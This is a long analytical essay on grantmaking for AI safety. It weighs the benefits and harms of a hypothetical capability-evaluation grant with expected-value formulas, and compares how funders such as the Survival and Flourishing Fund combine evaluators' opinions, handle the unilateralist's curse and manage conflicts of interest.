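| Estimate | Value used | Value at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 2 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| Chance of acceleration | 10% | 40% |
| Days gained | 0.5 | 2 |
| Risk added per day lost | 10 in a million | 40 in a million |

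So the grant becomes harmful once the chance of acceleration exceeds 40%. An error by a factor of four is plausible, since Christiano's estimate of how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI ranged from one to four weeks. Errors also multiply, so if the chance of acceleration is really 20% and the gain is a full day, the harm already equals the benefit.

The half-day estimate has to be an average, and the average may be much larger than the most likely figure. Suppose that acceleration, when it happens, is half a day 99 times in 100, but once in 100 the test leads to an idea that the whole industry lacks, and AI arrives 100 days sooner. The average is then about 1.5 days, which triples the expected harm to 1.5 in a million and eliminates most of the net value.

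The formula covers only one kind of harm, but an evaluator can subtract others in the same way. If there is a 5% chance that a fault in the scoring code falsely reassures officials, and that false reassurance would add 10 in a million to the risk, she should subtract another 0.5 in a million.

### Estimating days and risk

We can only roughly estimate how many days sooner a set of tasks would bring very powerful AI systems. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment in AI might bring such systems forward by one or two weeks. At that rate, half a day corresponds to roughly 0.15% more investment, or hundreds of millions of dollars by Habryka's figures for 2023.

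An economist's model gives a similar result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies' progress from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, a company would have to put about 0.3% more computing power into research to finish half a day sooner. Both comparisons suggest that half a day is a lot to gain from a few dozen tasks, so the estimated 10% chance of gaining it may be too high.

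The risk added by a lost day is harder to estimate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan separates the danger of having a powerful system, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a more powerful one, which depends on how far developers go and not on how fast. Slowing down doesn't reduce the second danger, and it prolongs exposure to existing systems. Delay therefore lowers the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that waiting gives people time to learn how dangerous a technology is and to build institutions to deal with it.

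A lost day could even reduce the risk. Gan assumes that the danger ends once the most powerful systems have arrived safely. If a company's existing systems are dangerous and its researchers are learning little, finishing sooner can mean fewer dangerous days. An evaluator who believed this would have to count acceleration as a benefit.

In Gan's main scenario, though, lost time is very costly. The scenario takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies go at full speed. One more month of delay then lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of

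1 − e^(−H)

so when that probability is about 75%, it changes by only a quarter as much as H does. A month is therefore worth about 2.1 percentage points, and a day about 680 in a million. This is a scenario and not a measurement, but it is 68 times the figure used for the agent test. With it, the expected harm of the test rises from 0.5 to 34 in a million.

An evaluator who adopted the higher figure could not leave the benefit at 2, however, because a warning is also worth more if time is more valuable. At 10 in a million per day, a benefit of 2 is equal to 0.2 days of extra preparation, or nearly five hours. The expected loss is 10% of half a day, which is 0.05 days, or a little over an hour. If the warning helps only by giving people time, then

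net value = r × (0.2 − 0.05)

where r is the risk added per day lost. The test is worth funding for any r above zero. The evaluator needs a figure for r to compare the test with other grants, but not to decide whether it does more good than harm.

### Adjusting for what would have happened anyway

The calculation so far assumes that without the grant there would be no warning and no acceleration. Let a be the share of the benefit that would have come anyway, and b the share of the harm. Then

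net value = (1 − a) × benefit − (1 − b) × harm

| What would have happened anyway | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% of both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 80% of the harm only | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 80% of the benefit only | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If another funder would have paid for most of an identical test, the grant achieves less but is still worth something. If companies were about to write similar tasks for themselves, the case for the grant is stronger. But the grant does more harm than good if 80% of the benefit would have come without it and none of the harm would have. For example, a government institute might be about to report on the same skills using secret tasks, which would give officials most of the warning without giving companies anything to train on. An evaluator who applied a single discount for replaceability to the whole grant would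 miss this, because such a discount can shrink the grant's net value but cannot change its sign.

If another funder could support the project, that is also evidence about it. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay that a funder who supports a project in another funder's field may only be acting slightly sooner than the other would have. Or the other funder may already have turned the project down for good reasons, in which case the evaluator should reconsider her estimate of the harm.

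A positive net value does not by itself justify a grant, because the money could do more good elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a "bar for impact", the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. If the agent test costs $500,000, it buys a reduction of 3 in a million per $1 million. With a bar of 4 in a million per $1 million, the test would not qualify for funding, even though it does more good than harm.

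### Whether protection gains on danger

Some evaluators prefer to ask whether a grant speeds up beneficial work more than dangerous work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this *differential technological development*. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, they should try to develop vaccines and sensors sooner and delay biological weapons.

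*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into advice for governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Its model is clean energy, which people deliberately advanced to replace fossil fuels. To use the approach, a funder must be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. The paper found that both are sometimes possible.

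Anders Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology in *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture changes a power station. A defensive technology, like a seat belt, reduces the damage without changing the source of danger. A substitute does the same job as the dangerous technology with less risk. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which people are adopting before quantum computers can break the older kind.

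An evaluator can reduce the idea to counting days. Suppose researchers need another 1,500 days to learn how to control very powerful AI, and such AI will arrive in 1,000 days. They are 500 days short. A fellowship that speeds up both safety and capabilities research by 1% saves the safety researchers 15 days and brings the AI forward by 10, so the shortfall narrows by five days. But if the safety researchers needed only 500 days, the same fellowship would save them five days and still bring the AI forward by 10, leaving them five fewer days to spare. A grant that speeds up both kinds of research by the same percentage can therefore be good or bad, depending on how much work remains on each.

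The approach works best when a technology has a direct and obvious effect. Sandberg warns that it is unreliable for general-purpose technologies, whose many uses are hard to predict, and AI is among the most general. Even specialists misjudge narrower inventions. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it for their stealth bomber.

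People can also disagree about which technology is protective. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes instead that AI is probably the most dangerous of the new technologies, so delaying it by another year might lower the total risk even if the others went ahead. An evaluator has to settle this question before she can draw any conclusion about the agent test from the approach.

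An older objection is that good and bad technology cannot be separated. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the parts of technology were too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. He thought that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for "perhaps half a decade". This is a strong objection to relying on secrecy forever, but a much weaker one for a funder like Tallinn, who expects dangerous AI within a few years and so might need only five years of separation.

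### Hits-based giving

With the invented numbers, the agent test has a 10% chance of speeding up AI and a 0.1% chance of leading officials to do something that matters, so it is a hundred times more likely to do harm than good. It is still worth funding because effective action by officials would lower the risk by 2,000 in a million, while speeding up AI would raise it by only 5 in a million.

In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky defended grants that will probably fail but could do enormous good. He considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths no better than one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, funded the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit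 with saving over a billion lives, and one such success could make up for many failures. A funder looking for such successes should therefore accept weak evidence and a low chance of success, as venture capitalists do when they invest in start-ups.

The comparison with venture capital fails when a grant can do harm. An investor in a limited company can lose only what she put in, even if the company does far more damage than that to other people. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing 10 units of good and 10 units of harm, and another will certainly do 3 units of good. If an investor could collect the value of the good and walk away from the harm, the risky project would be worth

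0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

to her, and she would choose it. A philanthropist is supposed to care about the people who suffer the harm, so for him it is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

and he should choose the safe one. The same mistake can spoil a whole portfolio. If one grant in ten does 100 units of good and the other nine do nothing, the portfolio is a triumph, but if each of the nine does 12 units of harm, it leaves the world 8 units worse off.

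A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a forum post that recommends the venture-capital approach, objected to a popular comparison between charity and prospecting for gold. A prospector can't find a negative amount of gold, but a funder can accidentally make an existential catastrophe more likely. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm in *Our grantmaking process*, but also warns that a bad grant, unlike a failed start-up, can be worth less than nothing.

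Karnofsky advised funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to use the worst case to decide how cautiously to proceed. But he noted that he had based his choice of historical examples on the size of their effects, "rather than on whether the impact was positive". In its current account of the policy, Coefficient Giving goes further and says it looks for projects where the worst case is "acceptable". It also admits that failed bets can have real costs. But the failures it describes all simply achieved too little: malaria research that has not yet saved lives, pandemic plans that Congress or others never funded, and scientific projects that stalled. A funder who mainly remembers failures like these will tend to treat zero benefit as the worst possible result.

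### Objections to the numbers

The most common complaint about calculations like this is that their precision is invented, since an exact-looking result can rest on a wrong input. In 2026 a University of Pennsylvania student calculated in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* that one new safety researcher does as much good as giving about $5.1 million a year to effective global health charities. The student used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group then pointed out that its estimate had been 25%, about 33 times as high, and the student could not remember where the smaller number had come from.

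Correcting the error made safety work look even better, so the student's conclusion stood. A more serious problem was that the model ignored the possibility of research doing harm. A commenter thought that much past safety work had been harmful because it made AI easier to sell. The student suggested a 90% chance that doubling the number of safety researchers lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The average is then a reduction of 8%. If the two chances were equal, the average would be zero, whatever the model's other numbers were.

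In the comments on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a reader defends such models by quoting a charity evaluator that builds them mainly to compare programmes and to make sure its staff think through the relevant issues. The agent test supports this view. The estimate of 1.5 in a million is a poor prediction, but the person assessing the grant has learned that she could be wrong by a factor of four without changing her decision, and that a rival test with secret tasks would be a reason to refuse. Someone who decides by instinct makes the same assumptions without writing them down, so nobody can correct them.

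The calculation is still likely to be too hopeful. Evaluators recommend the projects that look best to them, and a project can look good because it is good or because someone overestimated it. One remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical of similar grants. Suppose the net values of such grants are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve, her best estimate for the agent test is

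1.5 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.3

in a million. If similar grants instead do slight harm on average, with a mean of −0.5, the best estimate falls to −0.1 and she should turn the test down. Her opinion of safety grants in general then matters more than anything she has worked out about this one.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, objects to using expected value to weigh the risks of AI. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that expected value works properly with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin tosses, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is only an opinion collected from experts. Multiplying even a 1% chance by countless future generations gives a result that outweighs every present concern, including human rights. Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours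 dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Human rights abuses might weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat, but that route to disaster is hard to model and gets less attention.

Critics are right that these probabilities are opinions. But some decisions have no repeated trials to draw on, and officials who ignore an unprecedented danger are also relying on an opinion about how likely it is. It is better to label the guesses as guesses and check them later where possible. The objection about long causal chains is harder to answer, because an evaluator can subtract from a grant's expected benefit only the harms she has thought of.

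The complaint about countless future people affects some decisions much more than others. In the agent-test calculation, the benefit and the harm are both changes in the chance of the same catastrophe. If avoiding that catastrophe is worth V, the net value is

V × (2 − 0.5)

which is positive whether V covers only people now alive or everyone who might ever live. The size of V does matter when a funder compares the agent test with a hospital. Even without future generations, a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people now alive would make the test worth 12,000 lives on average. At a cost of $500,000 that is about $42 a life, roughly a hundred times cheaper than mosquito nets. A result like that should make the funder suspicious of the 1.5 before it makes him give up on mosquito nets.

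A grant that only slightly lowers the risk of a catastrophe can be sensible if that risk is substantial. Similarly, wearing a seat belt on one short drive lowers the risk of death by less than one in a million, but it is sensible because crashes are common enough for the habit to save many lives. The argument for a grant is much weaker if the catastrophe is far-fetched and only its enormous size makes the expected value positive. Which case applies to AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the student's post cites figures from 0.38%, for human extinction by 2100, to 25%.

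Loi and colleagues also object that dignity and justice cannot be added up, and no adjustment to the formula fully answers this. An evaluator who thinks it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it can give harm extra weight, and the agent test passes until she counts harm four times as heavily as benefit. But if she believes that a project violates somebody's rights, she should reject it for that reason, without relying on the calculation. Loi and colleagues are still open to borrowing quantitative methods, provided that justice and autonomy are not overlooked.

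### A cautious threshold

A body that distrusts its estimates of benefit could ignore them and reject any grant that is too likely to cause harm above a set level. It has to choose how likely is too likely, since almost any grant has some chance of doing enormous harm. Suppose it rejects any grant with more than a 5% chance of adding more than 3 in a million to the risk of catastrophe. The table applies this rule to four invented grants, with benefits and harms in millionths.

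| Grant | Benefit | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Net expected value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent test | 2 | 10% | 5 | 1.5 | Reject |
| Campaign for an AI law | 20 | 10% | 10 | 19 | Reject |
| Course for officials | 0.3 | 1% | 1 | 0.29 | Accept |
| Research fellowship | 1 | 60% | 2.5 | −0.5 | Accept |

A body that used only the threshold would wrongly reject the campaign, by far the most valuable of the four, because the campaign could backfire badly. It would also wrongly accept the fellowship, which does more harm than good on average but never enough harm at once to cross the threshold.

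The threshold works better if evaluators exaggerate benefits. Suppose every benefit in the table is really a fifth of the stated figure. The agent test is then worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it should be rejected, as it is under the threshold. An evaluator who trusted the original figures would have recommended it. The campaign is still worth 3, so the threshold still rules out a worthwhile grant. The case for a threshold is therefore strongest where benefits are speculative and evaluators have personal or professional reasons to believe in them.

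A stricter rule, known as *maximin*, would judge every option by its worst possible outcome. Bostrom rejected it because nobody can remove every existential risk. The worst outcome is therefore a catastrophe whatever people do, so under maximin they should do whatever they would most enjoy if the world were about to end. He proposed maximising the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. For the agent test, this gives the same answer as the formula, because the formula already measures everything by the chance of catastrophe. A threshold avoids maximin's absurd result by limiting only the risk that the grant adds, but it ignores the risk that remains after a refusal.

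A grant-recommendation body that uses a risk threshold doesn't have to estimate a grant's benefit, but it must still estimate the chance of acceleration, the days gained and the risk per day. Regulators would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The AI Futures Project has suggested that outside assessors limit each leading AI company to, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, and Gan points out that a regulator could enforce such a ceiling only if someone could assess the danger. The companies' limit would also be too loose for a single grant, since 1% is 10,000 in a million and the agent test would use up only a two-thousandth of that.

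A limit on each grant is also easy to get around. The non-profit could split the agent test into two applications with half the tasks in each. If each half added 2.5 in a million of harm, both would pass, and companies would end up with the same tasks. Even if no applicant split a project, 150 grants that each added just under 3 in a million could together add nearly 450 in a million.

The body could instead limit the expected harm of the whole round and favour the grants with the most benefit per unit of expected harm. The course for officials gives 30 units of benefit per unit of harm, the campaign 20, the agent test 4 and the fellowship about 0.7, so the body would fund the course first, then the campaign, and would not fund the fellowship. The non-profit would gain nothing by splitting the agent test. But the evaluators would again have to estimate benefits, which the threshold was meant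 to avoid.

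## Who should have the last word when evaluators disagree?

Two careful evaluators can apply the same formula to the agent test and get a positive net value in one case and a negative one in the other. If Maya thinks the published tasks might bring powerful AI forward by half a day and Tom thinks two and a half days, Maya gets a net value of 1.5 in a million and Tom gets −0.5 in a million. A body with several evaluators needs a rule for turning such estimates into a decision.

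### How the S-Process combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not ask its evaluators to vote. In the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good she expects every extra dollar to do. In 2021 she had three things to set: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. Suppose Maya values the agent test's first dollar at 10, thinks the non-profit could use at most $500,000, and draws a straight line. Once the test has x dollars, she values the next one at

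10 × (1 − x / 500,000)

which comes to 6 after $200,000.

The evaluators discuss their curves and revise them. The funder also draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that evaluator direct another dollar. Software then simulates where the money would go if he delegated it in different ways. In the 2021 simulation, each evaluator had a budget, and they took turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant they thought could use it best, given what it already had. At the end, the funder can adjust the amounts and can also make grants that were not endorsed through the process.

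Suppose Maya and Tom each direct $200,000. Maya prefers the agent test to every other option, even after it has received $200,000, so she gives it her whole budget. Tom thinks the test will do more harm than good, so he spends all his money on a course for officials. The test gets $200,000, the same amount it would have received if Tom had thought it harmless but not worth funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately gives enthusiasts this much power. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that excite all of them. This suits hits-based giving, because a project that will succeed enormously may look foolish to five out of six evaluators.

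The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators object publicly. It marks a grant with one asterisk for each Recommender who wishes to disendorse it, but the money still goes out. The only marked grant on the 2024 list, $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws, has two asterisks. In 2025 the fund put two asterisks on a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and one on a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology.

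In 2021, SFF initially let a single objector keep a grant off the published list, but not stop it. The evaluators unanimously gave up this power because anyone who didn't use it would seem to approve of the grant. Marking contested grants with asterisks is more open, but the asterisks come without a name or a reason, so outsiders cannot learn what harm the objectors foresaw.

SFF also uses a "synthetic mean" Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of the other Recommenders' curves. In 2024 it directed $1.69 million, about 9% of the total. The table gives examples from that round, which had six Recommenders on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks.

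| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,037,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 | $1,083,000 |
| Charter Cities Institute | $0 | $119,000 | $0 | $0 | $119,000 |
| The Future Society | $0 | $0 | $0 | $97,000 | $97,000 |
| Pour Demain | $0 | $0 | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

None of the twelve Recommenders allocated any of their own budget to The Future Society or Pour Demain, two policy groups, but the average of their opinions supported both. This can happen when many people like a project but it is nobody's favourite. Suppose three evaluators each rate a different project 10, the other two rate that project 0, and all three rate a fourth project 6. Each evaluator spends her own budget on her favourite, but the favourites average 3.3, so a budget based on the average ratings goes to the fourth project.

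The averaged evaluator therefore rescues projects with broad support but does nothing to stop a project that most evaluators think is harmful. SFF adds the averaged evaluator's recommendations to everyone else's, so even the lowest possible average would not reduce the amount an enthusiastic evaluator recommends for that project.

The average may also be too high. In 2021 an evaluator who thought a project harmful could do little more than value it at zero, and it is unclear from SFF's announcements whether curves can now go below zero. Suppose Maya values the agent test at 10 and five others each value it at −4. The true average is (10 − 20)/6, or about −1.7. If the five can go no lower than zero, the average becomes 10/6, or about 1.7, and the averaged evaluator might fund the test as well.

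### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, which then had almost no wild rabbits. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits and had not, but one person's decision was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, harmful acts happen too often, because the most optimistic person decides. This can happen even if nobody is biased. Some people will overestimate the value of an act and others will underestimate it, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of people. Auctions have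 the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

Suppose six evaluators consider a grant whose true value is −1. They make independent errors that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and each approves the grant if her estimate is above zero. A particular evaluator approves if her error is greater than 1, which happens 31% of the time. The chance that at least one of the six approves is

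1 − 0.69⁶ ≈ 0.89

The average of their estimates is much more accurate, with a standard deviation of 2/√6, or about 0.82. It is above zero only 11% of the time.

The table compares several rules, using the same errors for a harmful grant worth −1 and a good one worth +1. For the last column, we assume that half of all applications are harmful and half are good.

| Rule | Harmful grant goes ahead | Good grant fails | Average value per application |
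|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of six can approve | 89% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| One evaluator decides alone | 31% | 31% | 0.19 |
| Four of six must approve | 8% | 27% | 0.33 |
| The average must be above zero | 11% | 11% | 0.39 |
| All six must approve | 0.1% | 89% | 0.05 |

Giving the whole decision to one evaluator produces better results than letting any of the six approve the grant. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person may act. A body could also tell evaluators to correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before they act alone. Here, each would have to require an estimate of about 3.1 to cut the chance of funding the bad grant from 89% to 11%, and the group would then miss the good grant 40% of the time. Averaging the six estimates works better because it uses what all six know.

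The S-Process is a milder case than the top row of the table, because Maya controls only her own share of the money, which may be too little to start a project, and the others can try to talk her out of funding it. Real evaluators' errors are also correlated, which makes averaging less useful. If half the variance in their errors is shared, perhaps because they all trust the same well-known researcher, the harmful grant passes under averaging 26% of the time instead of 11%.

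Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. They can do this by sharing information, adjusting their own estimates, or following the group's decision while still thinking it wrong. A possible counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and showed how badly the war in Vietnam was going. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them.

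Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They also suggest that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have helped them. A grant-recommendation body could also be too deferential. If most of its evaluators have friends at the leading AI companies, a project to expose those companies' failings might depend on the one evaluator who does not.

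A sensible rule should distinguish disagreements about benefit from disagreements about harm. If one of six evaluators thinks a project is brilliant and the others think it useless, letting her fund it risks only money, and she may be right. If the others think it will hurt people who have no say, her enthusiasm is a poor reason to go ahead, because the most optimistic of six estimates is usually too high.

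### Vetoes

The Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports work on AI risk, had the opposite rule in 2019. Any member could veto any grant. If members had vetoed every grant whose value they estimated to be below zero, this would have been the rule in the bottom row of the table, which stops nearly every harmful grant but also 89% of the good ones. When there are as many harmful grants as good ones, that rule does exactly as badly as letting any one member approve a grant.

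Bostrom and colleagues consider this the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic person now decides. In their example from Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

Few people would use a veto that freely. Suppose members use it only when they think a grant is worth less than −3. A good grant worth +1 then has a 13% chance of being vetoed, while the harmful grant worth −1 has a 65% chance. A veto for serious harm can usefully supplement another rule. But it depends on members' restraint, and an evaluator who feels strongly about a project may easily believe that the harm is serious.

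### How well people and AI models judge proposals

In the invented example, each evaluator is right 69% of the time about whether a grant does more good than harm. Real evaluators may be less reliable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how much experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research, and whether AI models can predict their opinions.

Baig and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write 135 proposals, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often members of different pairs preferred the same proposal.

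Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time overall, so talking alone did not increase agreement. Agreement after discussion was 68% when counting only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

These figures are less damning than they look. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

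r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement of 53% then means that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% means 80%. The majority of five judges who are each right 62% of the time would be right 72% of the time, so it is worth paying for several opinions even when each one is poor.

Recordings of the discussions showed why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Better reading and preparation could prevent most of those. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work on new problems, and 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. These disagreements are harder to resolve, and Maya and Tom's dispute over half a day or two and a half days is one of them.

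For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The AI models agreed with them between about 41% and 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which are closer to the comparisons a grant evaluator has to make.

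A body could therefore use such a model as one more opinion, but had little reason in August 2026 to prefer it to an experienced person. The study also measured agreement rather than which proposals were better, since nobody carried them out. The researchers were judging quality, with no special attention to harm. A proposal can be excellent research and still help AI companies, so agreement about whether the agent test is dangerous might be lower still.

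### Speculation Grants and rewards for success

The curse could be much worse among the roughly forty Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), because any one of them can approve a quick grant. Suppose all forty judged a seriously harmful grant, worth −4, with the same errors as before. At least one would approve it 60% of the time, compared with 13% for a group of six. Few applications probably get forty careful readers, and budgets are limited. Still, SFF warned in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* that these grants might not match its long-term vision.

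The adjustment of budgets after each round, which SFF calls "impact futures", gives Speculators a reason to be careful. If a Speculator has given away $50,000, the next round's evaluators compare those dollars with the most valuable dollar in the round, which counts as $1, so the grant can count for at most $50,000. If she is also one of the evaluators, SFF removes her own values from the calculation. Tallinn then chooses a total sum for topping up budgets, and each Speculator's share is

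total sum × value of her grant / value of all the Speculation Grants

She never receives the money herself. A successful Speculator just gets to recommend more grants.

Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) had already raised a similar concern in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. In an impact market, investors pay for a charitable project early and later sell the credit for it to a funder who likes the results. Like shareholders in a limited company, they profit if the project succeeds but are not liable for any harm it causes, so they can gain from backing a project that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

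In December 2022, one of the pair raised the problem with SFF in a comment on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, the programme's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. They asked what would happen if a grant had a 10% chance of looking better than all the other Speculation Grants combined, but was harmful on average. If a grant's value could not go below zero, a Speculator who wanted a larger budget might well approve it, especially if she expected the other Speculators to refuse.

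Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budgets, a Speculator loses everything she spent on a grant that the evaluators consider worthless. She seems to lose no more on a disastrous grant, because the fund describes only an upper limit on the value of a dollar and no penalty for harm.

An invented example shows how tempting the gamble could be. Suppose Speculators make twenty grants of $50,000, and Tallinn tops up their budgets with $1 million. One grant has a 10% chance of looking a hundred times as valuable as each of the others, and a 90% chance of doing harm. If it succeeds, it counts for $50,000 and the other nineteen count for $500 each, so its Speculator receives

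$1,000,000 × 50,000 / 59,500 ≈ $840,000

A 10% chance of $840,000 is worth $84,000, so she gains an average of $34,000 of budget by approving it. The limit of $1 per dollar does not prevent this, because a very large success reduces the value of everything else.

If SFF took a further $50,000 from her budget whenever the evaluators judged the grant harmful, she would lose $11,000 on average and have no reason to gamble. Commenters on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's warning suggested similar penalties for impact markets, such as compulsory insurance or a deposit that funders could destroy. SFF could impose such a penalty more easily, since a Speculator's budget is only an entry in a spreadsheet.

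The danger is smaller at SFF than in a real market. Speculators make no personal profit, and a harmful grant could damage their reputations. The evaluators usually judge a grant within months, when they still know more about its prospects than its results, so they are less likely to be swayed by a lucky outcome. In 2021 their scores also varied far less than a hundredfold. But judging early also means that a harm that appears two years later will not reduce anyone's budget.

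The evaluators sometimes think much less of a grant than the Speculators did. In 2024, a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies AI and moral theory had a Speculation Grant of $480,000, but the evaluators recommended $32,000. The laboratory was entitled to the larger sum. The difference was more than half of the $850,000 by which Speculation Grants exceeded recommendations that year. A low recommendation does not mean the evaluators thought the work harmful, but if they had, their judgement would have come too late to stop the grant.

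### Evaluators and funders with shares in AI companies

These rules work best when evaluators want the same thing and make different mistakes. Owning shares in AI companies can undermine both conditions. Suppose Maya owns $2 million of shares in an AI company and has to judge a campaign for a law that would lower their value by 5%. She would lose $100,000 if the campaign succeeded. She may sincerely believe that this doesn't affect her judgment, but Ofer and Cotton-Barratt point out that even the most careful people can deceive themselves when a large profit is at stake. If four of the six evaluators own the same shares, they may all lean the same way, and averaging the evaluators' opinions will not remove that bias.

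In 2021 SFF's evaluators declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to it. Recusal is fairly easy under the S-Process because another evaluator can still fund the project. The 2025 results are consistent with such a rule. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both Recommenders on the Main Track. The institute received a recommendation of $1,607,000. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track, and nearly all the rest came from the Freedom Track.

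Rules like this work well when an evaluator has ties to the applicant. Shares in an AI company are harder to deal with, because they give her an interest in applications from people she has never met. The agent test might move the share price by embarrassing the company or giving it something to advertise. If every evaluator with such shares withdrew from every application that might affect them, a body could lose many of its best-informed evaluators. It would be more reasonable to ask evaluators to disclose their holdings to the body, and to withdraw from judging applications to test the models of a company they hold shares in or to campaign for its regulation. This would not satisfy outsiders, because they cannot check the investments of unnamed evaluators, who made up half of SFF's twelve Recommenders in 2024.

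A funder cannot withdraw so easily, since the money is his. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic. SFF's recommendation for PauseAI Global, which wants to halt the work Anthropic does, suggests that these investments have not decided every recommendation. A funder could still reassure people by promising to accept the evaluators' recommendation on any grant that directly affected a company he partly owned.

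That promise would not entirely remove the shares' influence. If Anthropic's share price fell by half, Tallinn would probably have less to give away the following year. Evaluators who want to fund more projects and applicants who hope for grants may therefore benefit from the company's success without owning shares. Tallinn could sell his shares and set the proceeds aside for grants, but if he expected the price to keep rising, he would expect selling to leave him with less to give away in the end.
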